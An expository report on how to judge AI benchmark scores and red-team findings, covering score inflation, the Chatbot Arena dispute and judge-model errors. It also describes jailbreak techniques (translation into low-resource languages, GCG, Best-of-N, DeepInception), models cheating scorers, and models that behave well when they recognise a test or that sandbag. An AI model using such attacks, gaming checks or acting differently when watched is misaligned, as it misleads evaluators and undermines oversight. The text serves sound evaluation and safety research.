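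A developer can also report a score from a reasoning setting that its customers can't use. After launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed Sol's published score on ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The score was one of five figures that changed in the launch post after publication, so a copied score needs a date as well as a source.

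A link between a developer and the owner of a test is another concern. A company that paid for a benchmark may have seen some of the questions or influenced what the test measures. Its score may be honest, but readers who don't know about the link won't think to question it. Epoch AI discloses that some of its benchmarking projects are commissioned. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, names its donors, and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about testing it.

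### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Developers can also test unreleased models there under codenames. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argue that this lets a few companies try many variants and publish only the best rating. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of these researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

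Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even if all the models are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten identical models, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points above the true rating. With 27 identical models, it will be about 20 points above.

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which picking the best of ten variants added about 100 points. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this number follows from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. The objection is fair, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires ratings that vary by about 65 points, far more than chance alone would normally produce. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it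 disappears as new votes arrive.

The effect could be larger when there are fewer votes. LMArena cites one rating of 1069, plus or minus 27. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would be overrated by about 28 points. New votes correct this. If luck has added 11 points after 3,000 votes, 3,000 more would roughly halve the error, and 27,000 more would reduce it to about one point. But a new model gets much of its publicity in its first few days, before many of those votes have come in.

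New votes don't correct the rating of a variant that is better at winning votes than at anything else. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them adapt their models to its users. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena notes that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data can help on similar questions, but not how much it raises a rating based on human votes.

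Meta also gave LMArena a different variant of Llama 4 from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and added the public version to the site.

The site, now called Arena, has since become more open. Its April 2026 policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models. Arena has also published its ranking code and part of its data, and it has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, the site promised to mark a rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

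Singh and colleagues had also asked for publication of every private result and a strict limit on variants, for example three at a time, but the changes LMArena announced included neither. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models. Because the leaderboard lists only released models, readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried before choosing one.

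### What different organisations accept

Organisations that collect scores differ in how much evidence they require and in who runs the test.

| Organisation | What it requires | Who runs the test | How it marks unverified results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | A public model from a major provider, or open-source code that anyone can run | ARC Prize, on tasks it keeps from the public | Lists them on a separate community leaderboard as self-reported |
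| Epoch AI | For outside results, an official leaderboard or primary source | Epoch AI for some benchmarks, outside testers for others | Keeps them in a separate table with a source for each |
| Artificial Analysis | A model it can test under its standard settings | Artificial Analysis | Labels some figures as estimates until it has run its own tests |
| Hugging Face | The benchmark, the task and the score | Anyone | Gives results proposed by outsiders a "community" badge |

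ARC Prize has the strictest rules. When it chooses to verify a community submission, it compares the score on public tasks with the score on its semi-private tasks, which it shows to model providers only during testing. It accepts the result if the two scores are within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A large gap suggests that someone tuned the system to the public tasks. The limit for ARC-AGI-3 is loose. ARC Prize says the semi-private games are easier than the public ones, so a general system should score higher on them, but a system that scored 70% on the public games and 56% on the semi-private ones would still pass.

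ARC Prize is less consistent about scores it hasn't verified. Its submission repository, *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard*, calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design" and says the website won't display them. But the website's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* does display them, with a warning that ARC Prize can't confirm they are authentic.

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, usually several times per model, and publishes full logs for most of them. It takes other results from outside sources, particularly for benchmarks that would cost too much to run. It combines both in its Capabilities Index, a single measure based on 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. It reduces this bias by including its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which appear whether they are good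 or bad. However, someone who sees only the index can't tell how much a model's score depends on results its developer reported.

Artificial Analysis uses standard prompts and settings, so developers can't choose a favourable harness, and it keeps some test sets private. It retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent connection failures. It revises its index often, so Raschka, who republishes the scores, checks the exact model and index version before updating his copy.

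Hugging Face has accepted results from anyone since February 2026. It keeps a version history, so readers can see later edits, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). But EvalEval, the research coalition behind Evaluation Cards, notes that a model's owner can reject proposed results or hide them on the model's page. A page with only good scores may therefore be incomplete.

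"Verified" also has several meanings. At ARC Prize, it means that ARC Prize ran the test. Hugging Face gives a verified badge to tests that ran on its own computing service with the Inspect software, according to its *Hub documentation*. That badge helps establish where a score came from, but not how many earlier attempts the submitter kept private. On Evaluation Cards, the badge confirms only that the result came from the organisation's own account, as EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* explains, so a developer could get it for a score that nobody else has checked.

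### GPT-6 Astra's two verified scores

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra itself, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI for the results. But "Astra's verified score on ARC-AGI-3" could refer to any of 12 numbers, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
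| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and very little with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. In the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort. That may be partly chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. The same policy limits a run to $10,000, with no stated exception, but ARC Prize lists costs for Astra ranging from $17,332 to $49,791.

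OpenAI's launch post gives a score of 99.9% and says that Astra has saturated the benchmark. According to TNW, an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. The 99.9% figure is the best of the six adapter results. Choosing it added only 1.3 points, but choosing the best result could change the ranking on a test with closer scores.

A company that plans to build on OpenAI's service can use the features in the Provider Adapter, so the 99.9% score is closer to what it would get. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the 62.7% score, because ARC Prize tests every model with the same Standard harness. Astra and Sol can't be compared as well with the provider's features, because Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's own test on the public games, which are harder than the semi-private ones.

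In July, two months before Astra's launch, a coding agent called baseline1 already had a self-reported score of 99.0% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, at a cost of $400. Its software built and checked a working model of each game before planning its moves. For a useful comparison, a citation of Astra's result should therefore read "99.9% on the semi-private games, with the Provider Adapter, at high effort".

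### Discounting a self-reported score

An evaluator who doubts a developer's score can keep it but subtract the expected inflation and give it less weight, because the true inflation is uncertain. Suppose an independent test gives a model 60 with a standard error of 3, and the developer reports 68 with a standard error of 1. The evaluator expects the developer's score to be 4 points too high, give or take 4.

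1. Subtract the expected inflation: 68 − 4 = 64.
2. Combine the two sources of uncertainty: √(1² + 4²) = 4.1.
3. Weight each score by one over its squared standard error. The independent score gets 1/9, or 0.111, and the adjusted score gets 1/17, or 0.059.
4. Take the weighted average: (0.111 × 60 + 0.059 × 64) / 0.170 = 61.4.
5. Calculate the new standard error: 1/√0.170 = 2.4.

The developer's score gets about 35% of the weight. Including it reduces the standard error from 3 to 2.4, roughly as much as making the independent test 50% longer. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about inflation.

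| Assumed inflation | Combined score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with no uncertainty | 67.2 | 0.9 |
| 0, give or take 4 | 62.8 | 2.4 |
| 4, give or take 1 | 63.3 | 1.3 |
| 4, give or take 4 | 61.4 | 2.4 |
| 4, give or take 10 | 60.3 | 2.9 |
| 8, give or take 4 | 60.0 | 2.4 |

Uncertainty about the inflation in a developer's score can matter as much as the expected inflation. If the expected inflation is 4 points, widening the uncertainty from 1 point to 10 lowers the result by 3 points and leaves the developer's score with almost no influence on it.

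Discounting makes sense only if both scores measure the same thing. Averaging Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% would give 81.3%, which doesn't describe the model under either condition. Before discounting, the evaluator has to match the harness, the effort setting and the version of the test.

### How large the inflation is

Donahue (2026), in *Close, But How Close?*, compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship that supported the work, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points and found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

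That interval describes the average gap, but an evaluator with one score needs to know how much individual gaps vary. If the pairs are independent, an interval this narrow from 194 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. With an average inflation of 5 points and a standard deviation of 11, the combined score in the example is 60.2 with a standard error of 2.9, so the developer's score barely affects the result.

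The average gap may also be a poor guide to a typical score. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 5.0 unless a few very large gaps raise the average. SPAR does report a long tail of large gaps. Some of these may be matching errors, since a language model did much of the name matching and SPAR's own audit found 27 methodological problems.

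Epoch AI found much smaller gaps on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. It compared its own results with published scores for eight leading models and found no significant differences. This was a weak test, because a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. The average gap is better evidence, at only 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.0) across the seven models whose developers had reported a score.

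Using those figures in the example would give 65.6, with a standard error of 1.3. But the developer's score in the example is eight points above the independent one, while the largest gap among Epoch AI's seven models was 2.8 points. The evaluator should suspect that this developer used different settings, or that inflation is higher on this benchmark. There was also a large gap on GPQA Diamond, where Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI got 55% across 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings.

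An evaluator will often be unable to find out why reported scores differ. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. For results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers had filled in none. The best available estimate of inflation therefore comes from the same benchmark, with settings as similar as possible, though it may rest on very few models.

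### Discounting or exclusion

Developers can anticipate a fixed discount and inflate their scores to offset it. In the example, suppose the model's true score is 60 and the independent test also gives 60. If an honest developer reports 60, the evaluator subtracts 4 and the combined score is 58.6, which is 1.4 points too low. A developer who reports 74 for the same model gets 63.5, which is 3.5 points too high. Other developers then have a reason to inflate their scores too, and the evaluator has to keep raising the discount.

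The evaluator could reject a report that disagrees too much with the independent score. However, the adjusted score of 70 is slightly less than two standard errors from 60, so a report inflated by 14 points would just pass a common test for consistency. Without an independent score, the evaluator can't make this check. Excluding unverified scores removes the reward for inflating them and gives developers a reason to let someone else test their models.

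Readers also tend to overlook the caveats that make a discounted or unverified score acceptable. ARC Prize clearly labelled Astra's two harnesses, but TNW, a specialist outlet, missed the difference in its launch coverage and again in a follow-up article. People who copy a score are therefore unlikely to include a footnote about expected inflation.

But strict exclusion would leave many models without a score. Epoch AI can't run models that companies use only internally. Some benchmarks are too expensive for independent organisations to run, and ARC Prize normally tests commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month. Smaller developers would therefore disappear from the comparison more often than large ones. Strict exclusion would also remove about half of the scores that Donahue took from Epoch AI's database, because 177 of the 353 came from developers.

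A discounted score can still be useful when it is the only one available. If reported scores are inflated by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 11, a reported 68 becomes 63, with a 95% range of about 41 to 85. That range is too wide to rank the model against close competitors, but readers can still use it to conclude that the model is far better than one that scores 20.

The choice between the two policies should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A leaderboard can exclude unverified scores from its ranking and list them separately, as ARC Prize does. An analyst estimating the ability of an unreleased model may have only unverified scores, and should publish the assumed inflation with the estimate so that others can change it. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer may benefit from a low score, so the reported score may already be too low, and subtracting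 several points for inflation would then increase the error.

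## Judging red-team findings that cannot be fully checked

An evaluator can discount a developer's benchmark score by a few points, but a red-team finding often has no number to discount. It may be a single report that a model gave a tester instructions for making a weapon after a week of trying. The developer may have to change the model before releasing it if the report is accurate, but there may be nothing to fix if the instructions were nonsense or the tester left out part of the prompt.

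### One failure and a failure rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof". One genuine case proves that a model can fail in a certain way, however many attempts it took. To estimate how often the model fails, the tester has to define the requests, the methods and the number of attempts, and count the unsuccessful attempts. If the tester stops at the first success, the finding is still valid but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

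A reviewer can check a finding properly only if the report includes these records:

| Record | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt and sampling settings | The developer may have changed the model since, and some settings make rare answers more common |
| Full transcript | An excerpt can hide the instructions that led to the answer, or the point where the answer stops making sense |
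| Number of attempts, including failures | An answer that the model gives every time is a bigger problem than one it gives once in 1,000 attempts |
| Grading rule | "Success" may mean usable help or only the absence of a refusal |
| Independent reproduction | The original tester may have made a mistake or invented the result |

A few failed attempts to reproduce a rare harmful answer are weak evidence against a red-team finding. If a model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who repeats the prompt ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

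### Useless answers that count as successes

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it works. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The paper that made the claim had shown the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues got full answers that were mostly vague or incoherent and contained nothing anyone could use to make explosives.

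Many automatic graders at the time counted any answer without a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues built a grader, StrongREJECT, that scores refusals 0 and other answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they are. They compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to give higher ranks to jailbreaks that people considered weaker.

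Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak because its makers removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to reduce the quality of Dolphin's answers and lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless MMLU questions. A grader that checks only for refusals therefore gives high scores to attacks that leave the model unable to help.

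Different graders can give very different results for the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic and three other languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model graded the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had not validated the Qwen3 grader, so 2.7% may be too low, but Vicuna's answers show that 96.0% is much too high.

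### Errors by automatic judges

Safety benchmarks now commonly use a language model to judge whether responses are harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' responses to 400 requests. It called 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful under one version and 37.5% under another. Most of this variation came from small differences in wording. The share judged harmful varied most for copyright requests, by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe and MiniMax M2 safest under almost any wording, but models in the middle often swapped places. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

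*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human raters. The study ran five attacks on four open models, and people rated 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also reports that the lowest ratings were the most common, which fits 22%. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

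This looks very different from StrongREJECT's close agreement with people in 2024, partly because people rated only responses the judge had flagged, which leaves out the harmless ones it correctly passed. There are also many chances for a judge to make a mistake during these attacks. Best-of-N, for example, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and selects the response that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

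*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. If an attack has a reported rate of 40% and people confirm 30 of 60 flagged responses, the corrected rate is 20%. The corrected rate is much better than the raw one, but the method needs new human labels for each attack and model because precision varies between them. It also ignores harmful responses that the judge missed.

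Harmful responses that a judge misses can make an unsafe model look safe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as restyling a response could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 0.24. With that increase, a judge that had missed 10% of harmful responses would miss 34%. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their built-in assumptions. An organisation with unusual safety rules should therefore test a judge on its own examples before trusting it to apply those rules.

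### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Two studies can both report an attack success rate but measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier paper's comparison of two attacks on Llama 2. GCG adds a string of odd characters to a request and refines that string over many steps. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model generates text. The earlier paper reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

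But GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and selected the best. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that changing the settings is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own tests that the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across most settings.

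They also sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88% with a similar number of attempts. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. A paper that reports the best of 50 attempts should also report how often the plain request succeeds at least once in 50 attempts.

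Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each could make. One attack, DeepInception, wraps the request in layers of fiction, and the other repeatedly rewrites it.

| Attack | Original set-up | Changed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% with one response | 66% with five responses |
| Rewriting | 64% with up to 25 responses | 16% with up to five responses |

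The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

The requests can also be flawed. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving as its developer intended.

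A judge can make two equally safe models appear to differ, even with the same requests and attempts. Like the rate of flagged cheating, the reported success rate depends on the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate as well as on the true rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. A judge with a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second, would produce these results. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

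An evaluator who has the saved responses from two studies can grade both sets with one validated judge and compare equal numbers of attempts. Without those responses, the difference between the studies' reported rates is usually impossible to interpret. Each study is still evidence that a certain failure is possible if it includes at least one convincing transcript.

### Findings with withheld details

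Testers may withhold a prompt or response because it would help attackers, a contract forbids publishing it, or it contains trade secrets. A reader can't check such a finding, but someone else may be able to.

A redacted transcript can keep the order of the messages, the refusals and the grading decision while removing the dangerous content. This can show that the model stopped refusing, but not that its answer was correct, which was the weak point in the Scots Gaelic case. Judging the answer takes an expert reviewer whom both the tester and the developer trust with the full text.

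Confidential reproduction gives readers more information. The reviewer receives the exact prompt, runs an agreed number of new attempts on the same model version and publishes only the number that succeed. If 12 of 50 attempts succeed, the estimated success rate is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 38%. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they no longer depend entirely on the person who made the claim.

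Testers can also choose questions whose answers are safe to publish. Souly and colleagues selected requests that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing a model's responses would reveal nothing new. This is a good way to show that a model's safeguards failed, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could provide dangerous knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

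Outside testers may not be able to attempt a reproduction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed that AI developers accept standardised flaw reports from outsiders and give good-faith researchers legal protection, as some software companies do. Standard reports would make findings easier to reproduce, and legal protection would make it less risky to try. But if a developer can still block publication, a lack of published failures is only weak evidence that its model is safe.

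### Deciding which reports to investigate

An evaluator with many unverified reports needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. Checking a report is worthwhile if:

probability that the report is true > cost of checking / loss from missing a real flaw

If a check takes 2 person-days and missing a real flaw would do as much harm as losing 100 person-days, the check is worthwhile when the report has more than a 2% chance of being true. An evaluator should therefore investigate even a report that is 95% likely to be false. If the check would confirm a real flaw only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%. If the harm were equal to losing 10,000 person-days, the threshold for a perfect check would be 0.02%. The evaluator has to estimate the harm independently, because otherwise anyone could get attention by calling their report critical.

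This rule can fail when many reports arrive at once, as happened to curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. The project paid people who found security flaws, and it received many worthless AI-generated reports. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven submissions arrived within 16 hours. If each took two person-days to check, the seven would have taken 14. Because the rule applies to each report separately, following it can require more work than anyone has time to do. Maintainers deciding whether to check a report should also count the other work they would have to give up, which raises the threshold for checking as more reports arrive.

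A quick first check can reduce the time spent investigating false reports. Suppose 100 reports arrive and five are real. Investigating all of them takes 200 person-days. If the maintainers first spend an hour on each, perhaps by running a script that the reporter must provide, they might reject 90% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones. About 14 reports would remain, and the total work, including the first check, would be roughly 41 person-days. The maintainers would lose half a real report on average, worth 50 person-days, but save about 160 person-days of work.

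Rejecting everything written with AI would be much more wasteful. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. With the costs in the example, 100 good reports would justify checking every AI-assisted report if there were fewer than 5,000 of them. A ban is also hard to enforce. Stenberg tried asking reporters whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it, and people he banned could open new accounts.

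In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. This removes the reward for submitting many guesses, so it should raise the share of reports that are real, although it may also deter some skilled researchers. An AI developer that pays for jailbreaks could instead pay only after an independent party reproduces them, which would keep the incentive for good reports and make bad ones less profitable.

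### Reassuring results from tests the model recognised

So far, the main danger has been false reports of failure. A report of good behaviour can also mislead if the model behaved well because it recognised it was being tested. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to estimate how much this affected its results.

Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one saying the model was being tested and one saying it was having a conversation. It subtracted one recording from the other to get a pattern representing the difference. Anthropic then suppressed this pattern while the model repeated a range of safety tests. For comparison, it also suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

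Suppressing the testing pattern moderately increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator. Suppressing three other patterns related to evaluation awareness, or unrelated patterns, had much smaller effects. Rates of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero in tests designed to provoke them.

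Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse after release than the ordinary tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the pattern removes a protection that would also work after release. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the increase is more useful as evidence of a possible problem than as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves after release.

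The near-zero results are also less reassuring than they look. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words to look for unstated awareness of being tested. With the pattern suppressed, the model almost stopped saying it was being tested, but the tool still found signs of awareness fairly often. The model may have behaved well partly because it still recognised the test.

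A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and found no explicit case of this. It also checked about 200 tasks for declines in ability during training and found eight. Most had an explanation, such as refusals, but two had no clear one. Anthropic thinks those two were harmless variation, but acknowledges that its checks could miss subtle underperformance that the model never mentions.

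Evaluators should keep a good result when the model recognised the test, because it still rules out a model that misbehaves even when it knows someone is watching. But they should give it much less weight as a prediction of behaviour in real use. Suppose a model behaves well in 200 runs and shows signs of recognising the test in 180 of them. All 200 runs would put the failure rate below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The 20 runs without such signs put it only below about 14%, assuming the evaluator noticed every case of recognition and those 20 runs were typical.

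Repeating the test under more realistic conditions is better than guessing how much to discount the result. Anthropic re-ran 9,000 past requests from its own staff's coding work with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage, which puts the rate of detectable sabotage on such requests below about 0.03%. But ordinary coding requests are unlikely to provoke sabotage, so evaluators also need to test realistic versions of the situations most likely to provoke it.

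## Verifying the evaluation process itself

Even a careful evaluator may test the wrong model, use a broken scorer or change the questions after seeing the results. Outsiders can catch some of these problems with little effort if they have good records and can do a few extra runs. Stronger checks use secure hardware or a mathematical proof, so that readers don't have to take the evaluator's word for the score.

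### Published settings and reruns

An evaluator makes a result checkable by publishing the exact model version, settings and logs, and by fixing the versions of the benchmark and harness so that others can run the same test later. When evaluators can't release transcripts because the questions are private or the logs contain trade secrets, CAISI suggests that they describe their configuration and how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating. It also wants benchmark designers to document what tools, internet access and rules a test assumes.

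A rerun usually won't reproduce the model's answers word for word. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, with the models set to always choose the most likely next token. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. Evaluators therefore have to compare scores and allow for chance. If a model scored 75% on 200 questions, it could score anywhere from about 66% to 84% on an independent rerun without casting doubt on the first result. Comparing the two runs question by question is more sensitive, but it requires the original log.

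A rerun can reveal an invented score or a wrong setting, but not a fault that both runs share, such as an answer file in the working directory.

### Control tasks with known outcomes

Control tasks can reveal such faults because the evaluator already knows what the result should be.

| Control | Expected result | What a surprise suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The scorer or the test environment is broken |
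| An empty answer | Fail | The scorer gives credit for nothing |
| A correct solution written independently | Pass | The scorer accepts only one way of solving the task |
| A task with no solution | Fail | The model fooled the scorer or got the answer from it |
| An older model with a known score | About the same score | The harness or the hosting service has changed |

An evaluator can try the reference solution and an empty answer on every task, because neither requires a model. But these checks miss some faults. OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected working solutions, and a test like that can still accept the reference solution. Only a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would expose the fault.

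Unsolvable tasks are useful for finding cheating because any pass must be false. The hacking task that UK AISI accidentally made impossible served as this kind of control. If a model cheats successfully on 5% of its attempts at unsolvable tasks, there is a 64% chance of seeing at least one false pass in 20 attempts. The rate on ordinary tasks may be lower, since a model that can't make honest progress has more reason to look for a shortcut. Unsolvable tasks are therefore better for finding loopholes than for estimating how much cheating has inflated a score.

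### Held-out questions and hash commitments

Keeping questions secret protects them from training contamination, but it also prevents readers from inspecting them. An evaluator could drop the questions that a favoured model failed, and nobody outside would know. A hash commitment makes such a change detectable:

1. Before the test, the evaluator puts the questions and a long random number in a file.
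2. The evaluator computes the file's hash and publishes it with a date.
3. After the test, the evaluator gives the file to a reviewer or publishes it.
4. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash. If even one character has changed, the hashes won't match.

The random number prevents readers from guessing the prediction behind a hash. Without it, a reader could uncover a prediction such as "the model will score 62%" by hashing that sentence with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and checking which hash matched.

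Evaluators can also make a dated commitment to their rules for handling flagged runs, which would show that they chose the rules before seeing the scores. This choice can matter a great deal, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR handled flagged runs.

An evaluator who wants to keep most of the questions secret can hash each one separately and publish the list of hashes. A reviewer then picks some at random to inspect. If 50 of 500 questions are defective, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

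A commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed. The questions may still be bad, or a developer may already have seen them. An evaluator could also commit to ten sets of questions and reveal only the most convenient one, so a public register should allow only one commitment per test.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest that a developer could publish the hash of a private benchmark and use the benchmark to compare successive models. They acknowledge that the scores would mean little on their own, because readers wouldn't know what the benchmark measures.

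Secret questions also stop being fully secret once someone uses them. If the developer hosts the model, the developer's servers receive every question. CAISI recommends a more limited kind of secrecy for coding benchmarks, in which the scorer has extra tests that the model can't see. These tests check different values from the visible ones, so they can catch a program with hard-coded answers.

### Checking which model answered

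An evaluator who uses a hosted model also needs to know that the host ran the model it named. The host could save money by running a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its weights at lower precision. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test to check this, which needs only the text the host returns and a trusted copy of the model.

The evaluator sends the same 25 prompts to both, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and measures how similar the answers are. A simple measure is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The evaluator then calculates:

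distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the two models were the same, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

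In simulations with a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4% for changes such as quantisation and watermarking. It was much weaker at distinguishing full precision from 16-bit precision, which many people consider acceptable for running a model. It detected most substitutions of an entirely different model every time, but detected substitutions between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

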